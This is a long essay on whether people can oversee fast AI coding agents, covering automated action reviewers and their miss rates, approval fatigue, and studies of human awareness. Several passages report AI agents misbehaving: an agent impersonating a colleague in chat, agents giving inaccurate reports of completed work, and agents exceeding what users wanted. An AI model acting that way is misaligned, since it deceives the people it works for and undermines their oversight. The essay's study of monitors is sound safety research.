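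At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the price fell by more than 5%.

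At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group, says prices rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The five-second halt was too short for anyone to work out what had happened. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange didn't carry any out. New buyers could therefore line up before the next sale. The fund's program was still selling into a rising market at about 2:51. So if the halt helped, it did so without stopping the program or giving anyone an overview.

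The timing is well documented, but there is no comparable crash without a halt, so nobody can know how prices would have moved without one. The regulators' staffs report that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those seconds. The two Commissions expressed no view on the findings.

Other pauses that afternoon may have made things worse. Many firms' own trading systems had stopped automatically when prices fell, to give people time to assess the situation. Some firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew from the market completely. A few went back to trading by hand but could cover only some securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.

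The exchange's halt stopped all traders, whereas the firms' pauses removed some traders from a market that kept moving. The same distinction probably matters in a shared folder. If one agent pauses while colleagues and other agents keep editing, its information about the files becomes more out of date. A short freeze on everyone's changes would keep that information current but would also interrupt people who had nothing to do with the problem.

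### What slowing gives up

Many people use an agent because it is fast. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let software approve the agent's actions submit about 25% more pull requests than others. The customers who switched may already have been keener users, so the setting may account for only part of the difference.

A company that adds pauses can't count on its rivals to do the same. Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel* describes engineers who each handle five to seven agents, and sets a goal of 100 agents per engineer by the end of 2026.

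Osmani replies that much of the extra speed is an illusion, because finished work can't be merged faster than a person reviews it. In his experience, he gets more code he is willing to merge from three agents he reviews well than from six he half supervises. Superset's engineers also blame their limit on the need for a person to review each agent's code. But this argument holds only if a person must review every change, which supporters of automatic checks deny.

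Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will get used to fast agents, as they got used to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

Markets partly solve the problem of rivals, because an exchange can halt every trader at once. After the crash, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" to halt fast markets briefly, and the SEC introduced automatic halts for all S&P 500 stocks. Competing software companies have no common exchange that could do this, but a single company can set the same rules for all its teams.

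### Judging the result

Supporters of the other approach accept that nobody will follow a fast agent, and try to make following it unnecessary. Their arrangement usually has four parts:

1. Narrow permissions limit what the agent can touch.
2. Software checks risky actions before the agent takes them and tests the finished work.
3. A complete log records every change, with its time and author.
4. An undo function restores an earlier state.

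The person sets the goal and judges whether the result meets it. In the shop, the programmer might write one test that no customer pays twice and another that no checkout page freezes for more than ten seconds. The agent's hidden 60-second wait would pass the first test and fail the second, so the programmer would catch the problem without reading any edits. To find out why the timeout was back at 30, they could look in the log and see the agent's change at 10:04 and their own save at 10:09, but only if the log also covers their editor.

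OpenAI similarly says that it sets clear technical boundaries for its coding agent, Codex, lets low-risk actions proceed quickly, handles riskier ones explicitly and keeps detailed records. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit a chosen folder and run local commands, and it needs permission for anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a second agent can decide on these requests in the user's place, considering what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. OpenAI's documentation stresses that this changes only the reviewer and doesn't widen the agent's permissions.

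Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. They report about 200 times fewer stops for human approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a comparable system. The agent can read files and edit anything inside the project folder without a check. A separate model checks most other actions, first in a quick pass that leans towards blocking and then in a slower pass over the actions the first one flagged. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the person has to step in.

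### What the checks miss

Both companies have published how many dangerous actions their checks fail to stop:

| Company | What they tested the check on | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study | 11% |
| Anthropic | Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
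| OpenAI | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial attempts to hijack the agent through text it reads | 0.7% |

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure because those actions came from real work, but it is only about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check rarely interferes with ordinary work, wrongly blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

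Anthropic defends the switch by comparing automatic checks with people who approve each action by hand. In the coding study, paid testers missed far more of the planted commands than the software did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and the two groups may have been doing different work.

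Speed still matters when software does the checking. If all seven refusals in OpenAI's illustration were correct and the reviewer misses 9.7% of dangerous requests, as it did in the artificial cases, about one dangerous action would get through in every 13,000 actions. An agent that takes 6 actions a minute would take 13,000 in about a day and a half, and one that takes 30 a minute would need just over seven hours. The real rate could be different, but at any fixed rate per action, a faster agent would get more dangerous actions through each day.

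For a shared folder, the bigger gap is that the checks don't cover most edits. Everything that went wrong in the shop happened inside the project folder, where both systems let the agent edit freely. Anthropic justifies this by pointing out that people can review such edits through version control, so the programmer still has to do the reading that the checks were meant to spare them, but at the end.

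Meta has also started to automate that final review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, largely because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Their system, RADAR, checks who or what wrote a change, estimates the risk that it will cause an incident, has a language model read it and runs tests. By the time of the paper, RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes.

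Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. The comparison is biased in RADAR's favor because RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, and Adams and colleagues say the figure isn't a causal estimate. It is still evidence that software can pick out many changes that don't need a human reader. If so, Osmani's argument about the pace of review applies only to the other changes.

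Meta also slows its agents. It sets a daily cap on the changes each kind of automated task can produce, ranging from 10 to 2,000. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set time before they merge, so that a person can still reject them. A task that has caused an incident in the past 60 days can't merge changes without review. These limits give people time to react if something looks wrong, without requiring anyone to read every change.

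Tests catch only what somebody thought to test. If the programmer had written a test for double charges but none for freezing pages, the 60-second wait would have passed. Each surprise can become a new test, but only after it has affected a customer. Other kinds of work have fewer automatic tests. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception because programs can verify its outputs and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the result, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with.

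### What undo can't reach

An undo function restores files, but it can't unsend an email or take back a payment. The exchanges did something close to taking back payments after the Flash Crash, when they cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. But during the crash, traders were already worried that trades would be cancelled. A firm that had bought shares from one party and sold them to another could have one trade cancelled and still be bound by the other. The regulators' staffs list this among the risks that firms weighed before deciding whether to keep trading.

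An AI agent that goes back to an earlier state may also make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The paper also cites work in which restored agents repeated completed actions, including payments, so undoing and restarting the shop's agent could double-charge a customer again.

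In one example, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account in the company chat "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Rolling the agent back would have left the account with the wrong name.

A complete log helps only if somebody or something reads it in time. In 72% of the runs in the same study, something on record had contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues propose having an independent judge read this unused evidence. An AI model did the study's annotation, and no people worked alongside the agents, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to what happens in a folder that a programmer also edits.

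Supporters of checks and undo reply that permissions should limit irreversible actions in advance, as a narrower access key would have done in the PocketOS deletion. If an agent needs to take such actions, a person can approve each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security, since testers misled it. In effect, both companies slow the agent down for the few actions where a mistake would last.

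The people who make those few decisions need to understand the system well, but they will have had little practice if software handles everything else. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as an objection to the view that better tools will solve the problem, because explanations and logs still rely on the reader's judgement.

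## Does taking part in the work keep a person aware of it?

The programmer in the online shop lost track of the work while taking part in it. They had the settings file open, changed a line and saved it, and the save overwrote the agent's 60. So taking part doesn't guarantee awareness, but it may still help more often than it hurts.

People who want the person and the machine to share control, as Abbink does for cars, expect someone who does part of a job to know its state better than someone who watches, and to recover faster when the machine goes wrong. People who prefer taking turns or working on separate copies would expect someone working beside an agent to know little beyond their own part, but to catch up on the rest if given enough time at the handover. Those who would check only the result can accept that people know less, as long as the finished work is just as good.

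### The out-of-the-loop problem

Someone is out of the loop when a machine does the work and they only supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But an operator who has only been watching is badly prepared to do so. Their manual skill has faded, and so has their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people retrieve best what they use often.

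Operators who take over from an automated system don't know what the plant is currently doing. Those who control a plant by hand keep in mind the conclusions and predictions they have drawn from the readings, which take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A programmer who takes over from an agent also lacks this background. They can read that the timeout is 60, but they didn't go through the reasoning that led to that value.

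Lost skill may be easier to repair than lost awareness of a situation. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1958 experiment in which people practised keeping a model plane level, stopped for one or two years, and then regained their old standard in about 15 minutes. But people can't learn the current state of a plant or a folder by practising, because it has changed in the meantime.

Giving the person something to do doesn't necessarily keep them aware. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The classic remedy was to have operators keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She adds that people who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they need for their own task, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in the others. Her paper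 is an argument based on other people's research, but that remark may be the most important one for shared folders.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the system failed. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while it was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had stopped working things out themselves and started taking in the system's answers.

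### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

The National Academies committee draws on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A result of 1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

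As the degree of automation went up, performance improved while the automation worked (average 0.51 across 16 experiments) but got worse when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (average −0.34 across nine). The analysts called this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Awareness also fell as automation increased (average −0.29 across 11 experiments). The navigation experiment had one of the clearest declines, at −0.84.

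The averages combine conflicting results. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported one of the two increases, in a test of several ways to divide a fast-changing control task between a person and a computer.

The analysts also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. The decline after a breakdown was much steeper in these experiments, at −0.90, though few of the six had measured it. The analysts concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out the actions. If this is right, which part of the work a person does matters more than how much they do. In the shop, a programmer who decides how to prevent double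 charges and lets the agent type the code would be better prepared to take over than one who tidies the page layout while the agent makes the decisions.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also supports leaving a decision with the person. In a simulated flight task, the computer either found and attacked a target on its own, or found and identified it and left the final decision to fire to the pilot. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

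The National Academies committee reads the research as showing that intermediate levels of automation give people better awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. A large software project is probably closer to the complex systems they have in mind than to a navigation task. In nearly all the experiments, the automation also did one well-defined job, whereas a coding agent chooses its own steps.

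### Drivers who kept their hands on the wheel

The best-known result in favour of sharing control comes from a 2008 driving experiment by Flemisch and colleagues. De Winter and colleagues report that the automation failed without warning just before a curve, which put the car back under manual control. Drivers who had been sharing the steering through forces on the wheel stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed the steering over to the automation went off the road.

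Abbink takes this as evidence that drivers who share control stay in the loop. De Winter replies that the failure came at the worst possible moment, and that it is rare for a complete sensor failure to happen right before a curve with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits. He compares the risk with the accidents that automation prevents.

Another difficulty is that the drivers who shared the steering may have recovered because their hands were already on the wheel and pushing it, regardless of what they knew about the system. The nearest equivalent for a programmer might be having the right file open when the agent's mistake shows up, which saves some time but doesn't explain the mistake.

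A 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues is less favourable to Abbink. Help from the wheel kept drivers about a centimetre closer to the lane's centre, but it also made them drive faster, at 113.3 km/h against 105.7. De Winter thinks people used up the safety benefit by taking more risk. Abbink accepts that this happens but says designers can prevent it. The study partly supports him, because drivers didn't speed up when the forces on the wheel faded above a set speed. De Winter answers that a car could simply enforce the speed limit. Neither lane position nor speed shows whether the drivers knew more about what the car was doing.

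De Winter's own favourite experiment is about emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a car had to swerve around a pedestrian. Sometimes the automation steered correctly, sometimes it did nothing, and sometimes it steered into oncoming traffic. From the results, de Winter estimates the collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99% of the time and into traffic the other 1%:

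| Who steers | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong forces on the wheel | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak forces on the wheel | 228 |

Here the driver's share of the work causes most of the crashes. The estimate depends on the automation being nearly always right and the driver having almost no time, though de Winter argues that automation would still do better if it steered wrongly in a quarter of cases. For AI agents, the result applies best to the rare cases where an agent is about to do something irreversible, and even then only if the agent, rather than the person, is the reliable one.

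Taking part may keep people aware largely because it keeps them paying attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers using automation are less aware than manual drivers when they turn to other tasks. It also cites cases in which automation improved awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive and don't have to steer. Vasta and Biondi returned to the question in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (2025) because earlier studies disagreed, with some finding that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. If attention is what matters, a designer who keeps watching the canvas while CLEO draws could know as much as one who draws alongside it.

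The debaters ended with a hypothesis they could all accept, which keeps Petermeijer's advice to trade control in simple, orderly surroundings such as a motorway. In moderately complex surroundings, shared control should do best because the driver can correct errors as they occur. In the most complex ones, such as a crowded city centre, the driver may have to take full control. De Winter and colleagues drew this as a graph, which they labelled hypothetical. Its vertical axis is driving accuracy and safety, so it doesn't directly show what the driver knows.

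For AI agents, a "simple" task would probably be a narrow one with good tests, such as renaming something throughout a project. Fixing the double charges would be moderately complex, because the fix depends on something the programmer is changing for another reason. As agents improve, more tasks count as simple, and de Winter and colleagues expect the same of cars.

### People who write some of the code themselves

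Several recent experiments have measured what people know about work they did with AI. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers do small programming tasks in Java. Each person wrote one piece of code by hand, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the person to find them. Participants didn't know beforehand that they would be tested.

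| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

This resembles a shared folder, where somebody else changes a file after the programmer has worked on it. People did best with code they had written themselves, mostly because they remembered it. They credited memory with helping them find 59.3% of the errors they caught in their own code, compared with 34.3% in the code they had written with the chatbot.

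But the advantage of writing by hand was fairly small. Using the chatbot saved people ten minutes of writing, though they then spent half a minute longer searching for errors and missed a few more. Working with the chatbot also left people much better informed than not having seen the code at all. However, each piece of code was a single short method, people saw it again soon afterwards, and the experimenter told them to look for errors. A programmer in a real project has to suspect a change before looking for one. Several participants expected writing by hand to have a greater advantage on larger tasks.

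People also didn't always notice the gap. When Oertel and colleagues asked 33 of them to rate how well they understood the code they had written by hand and the code they had made with the chatbot, 18 gave both the same rating.

An agent leaves the person less to do than a chatbot does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had 54 people build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that gave more general help. They then answered questions about their code and extended it without the agent. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, the agent's users scored substantially lower on recalling their code and explaining its purpose. Beginners who used the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People understood more when the agent had written simpler code, so the agent's style matters as well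 as how much of the work the person does.

### Anthropic's experiment on learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 people, most of whom had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

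According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. A gap that size would be unlikely by chance, and the AI didn't save a significant amount of time. Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | Quiz score | Time taken |
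|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 24% | 31 min |

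The people at the top of the table let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. They scored higher than the average for people who did everything by hand. The people at the bottom were busy for the longest time. If this pattern is real, neither typing nor being active is what keeps a person informed.

Shen and Tamkin's study is weak evidence on this question. They assigned people to have AI or not, but people chose how to use it, and more curious or more able people may have asked more questions. The 26 people also fell into six groups, averaging about four each. The quiz tested knowledge of the Trio library rather than of a project's current state, so someone could score 100% without knowing that an agent had changed a timeout.

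Other experiments had similarly mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it. The gain was about a quarter of what students without AI learned in a study session, and a smaller part of it remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that such gains went mainly to people who had the AI explain concepts, while people who had it produce text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. The review also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved the immediate work but harmed later work without it, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

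In all of these studies, people chose how to use the AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The help may have held them back, or the weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked.

### From one steering wheel to thousands of files

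A person who shares control of a steering wheel can feel all of the steering through the wheel. But a project folder has thousands of items, and a person working on one of them gets no information about most of the others.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), fifteen people added to an existing program with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They worked faster but didn't understand the program any better, and ten said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand it. One explained that Copilot let them write code without having to think about "what other parts of the codebase my code was interacting with". The participants took part in the work, but dealt only with the code in front of them. Oertel and colleagues add that the people in this study who checked their work often understood the program better.

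While a person works on their own part, they aren't reading the agent's changes. In the earlier arithmetic, 45 changes were unread after ten minutes even when the person did nothing but read. If the person spends half of those ten minutes on their own edits, about 52 are unread, which is only seven or eight more, because the person couldn't have kept up anyway. So the person doesn't need to learn much from taking part for it to be worthwhile. They do need to learn about the right things, and if the agent's changes are spread evenly over 60 files and the person works in six of them, nine out of ten changes are in the other files.

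Abbink's argument therefore carries over well where the person and the agent work on the same small thing, such as one section of a web page or one function in a program, because the person's own work keeps bringing them back to what the agent has changed. It carries over badly to a whole project, where taking part can even make things worse if the person feels involved and stops checking the parts they aren't working on. The result about choices seems more likely to carry over. A programmer who has decided how the shop should handle a slow payment has a reason to care about the timeout wherever it appears, and knows what to ask when a number looks wrong.

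### An experiment that would test it

None of these experiments compares shared, traded and separate work with the same AI agent. De Winter and colleagues call for such tests in cars, with identical automation behind each arrangement. Petermeijer and others ran one on a test track, where a car steered too close to a parked car. Drivers who had handed over the steering took it back, which switched the system off. Drivers who shared the steering could correct the car without switching the system off, but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred sharing. As de Winter and colleagues describe it, the comparison covered drivers' actions and preferences but not what they knew.

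With a coding agent, the same comparison could work like this:

1. Researchers assign programmers at random to work in one live folder with the agent, to take turns with it in that folder, or to work on a separate copy and merge at the end. The agent, the task and the total time are the same for everyone, and the time includes reviewing and merging.
2. At moments nobody expects, the researchers hide the screen and ask questions. What is the timeout now? Who changed it last? What would break if it went down to 10?
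3. Half the questions are about files the programmer has worked on, and half about files that only the agent has touched.
4. Late in the session, the agent makes a harmful change like the 60-second wait, and the researchers record how long the programmer takes to notice it.
5. Other groups repeat everything with a faster agent.

The split in step 3 matters most. If taking part keeps people aware of the whole job, the programmers in the live folder should do better on both halves of the questions. If it keeps them aware only of their own part, they should do better on questions about the files they worked on and no better, or worse, on the rest. If the three groups differ on the questions but deliver equally good programs, there would be a strong case for judging only the result, at least for tasks with good tests.

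The first round of questions would be the most informative, because people who know that more are coming will start to memorise the folder. Oertel and colleagues avoided this by hiding the purpose of their study until the test began. The experiment would also need considerably more than their 35 participants to detect a gap of the same size, because each programmer would be assigned to a single arrangement. Their participants each worked both by hand and with the chatbot, which makes differences easier to detect, and even so the gap between the two only just reached statistical significance.

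## Do people take in what agents report and ask?

A programmer who works on six of a project's sixty files has to learn about the others from what the agent displays, logs or asks, which helps only if the programmer takes it in.

Defenders of displays, logs and approval requests expect people to catch problems if the information reaches them at the right moment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents operating a screen show the person their plan before any consequential step, ask for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside their usual scope, and let the person interrupt or take over.

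Critics such as Mitchell and colleagues expect people to stop reading agents' records, because the records are long and dense and the people who need them are busy with their own work. Requests for permission also become routine. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue" as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

### An office shared with a robot

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in Darmstadt with 50 people. They played a computer game in which a person and an AI agent, drawn as a robot, sort deliveries of books and documents in an office. Only the person can pick up the documents, and only the robot can fetch their labels. When the doorbell rings, one of them has to answer it in time or they lose the delivery. People saw only what was in front of them, so they could easily miss the doorbell.

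The researchers made five versions of the agent. Ten people played with each version, for three trials of eight minutes.

| Agent's autonomy | What it did when a change seemed useful | Messages sent | Response | Mean team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waited for commands | 0 | none | 206.0 |
| Low | Asked the person what to do | 2,181 | 27% answered | 197.4 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for a yes | 1,134 | 65.6% accepted | 203.3 |
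| High | Acted by itself, and sent suggestions only about the person's own work | 140 | 15% answered | 210.9 |
| Adaptive | Switched between these levels to suit the situation | 622 | 41.6% accepted | 220.0 |

People ignored most of the low-autonomy agent's questions, perhaps because it asked about nine a minute. But the high-autonomy agent sent fewer than five messages in a whole trial and got the lowest response. Its messages asked people to change what they were doing, and several participants found this annoying or felt it interrupted their plans. People also said they missed messages while concentrating on their own part of the job. Replying was awkward because they moved with the keyboard and answered with the mouse.

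According to the paper's abstract, the team with the adaptive agent performed best, but although its average score was the highest, none of the score differences were statistically significant. Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents did accept clearly more deliveries than the others. Those agents could answer the door without asking, so the clearest benefit came from not needing the person's attention.

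This agent, from before 2025, followed fixed rules and sent simple messages, whereas current agents write long accounts of their own work. The researchers also didn't test what people knew, so someone who left a message unanswered may have read it and sensibly ignored it. In newer experiments, researchers give people work that looks right but contains a fault, and record whether people find it.

### Checks that miss the fault

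In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited their file directly. Each person got two tasks of each kind:

- **Correct work:** the agent's code met all the requirements.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

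The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but they could also read the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

People caught 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Their confidence in these tasks averaged 4.13 out of 5, and it was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. The paper gives no catch rate or average confidence for the other two kinds of task. It reports that people readily identified visible failures, which is unsurprising because they couldn't finish until the checks passed.

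In one task, the agent had to subtract a gym member's refunds from their charges, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
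| Checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that showed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed it through a specific test | 26 |
| Found and fixed it another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the study required, so most weren't simply clicking through. But someone who asks the agent to check its own code still hasn't decided what could be wrong with it. One participant copied the instructions and told the agent to handle the unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what those were.

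Typing was a poor sign of careful work. When people caught a defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, and they took almost twice as long. They were probably reading or thinking during those pauses, so counting clicks and replies may be a poor way to measure a person's attention.

Beginners caught about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

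Some professional developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, according to interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026).

The 39% catch rate depends heavily on the defects chosen, since it ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for the refunds. The tasks were also short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. But each task involved a single function, and a defect spread across several files would probably be harder to find.

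### Reports that make a wrong answer convincing

When an agent works on the web, its user often knows what it did only from its report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a browser and lists its steps with screenshots.

In their first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. It did this six times, and three people noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

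For the last study, the researchers redesigned the report to include a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence. Participants judged some answers with this report and others with the standard one.

| | Standard report | Redesigned report |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
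| Confidence (out of 7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new report helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to report it as met.

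In all three studies, people relied on whether the agent's process seemed sensible. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often gave this as their reason. But a sensible process can still go wrong at a single step. In the shop, the report "I found the timeout problem, fixed it and tested the fix" would describe a sensible process but leave out the hidden 60-second wait.

### Watching the agent and missing the page

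People can also watch an agent as it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects them from manipulative web designs, such as an already ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others done by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with Operator's actions.

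The paper's table shows that people avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often when supervising Operator than when working alone, two less often, and four every time either way. The paper nevertheless counts 14 as less successful under supervision. People also noticed less when supervising. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

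Operator itself probably deserves some of the credit for the better results. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. These five were also where people did worst when supervising:

| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already chosen for the user | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
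| Forced sharing of information | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |

If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, supervision helped least where the agent already did well, and people still fell for many of the designs it had left for them to handle. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

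Thirteen participants said they had to guess why Operator made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and the moving page. But participants nearly always examined its explicit requests for confirmation, for example before it placed an order. These requests came at obvious moments, and people cared about the money.

### Careless consent or sensible delegation

Coding agents make requests much more often. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

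A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, someone who reads every request carefully approves 99%, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who reads none. Testing people with a request they should refuse is more informative. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 13.6% blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

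The decline fits approval fatigue and earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, and didn't always understand permission requests. But Anthropic used its result to argue for its automatic checks, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than people who could lose their own files.

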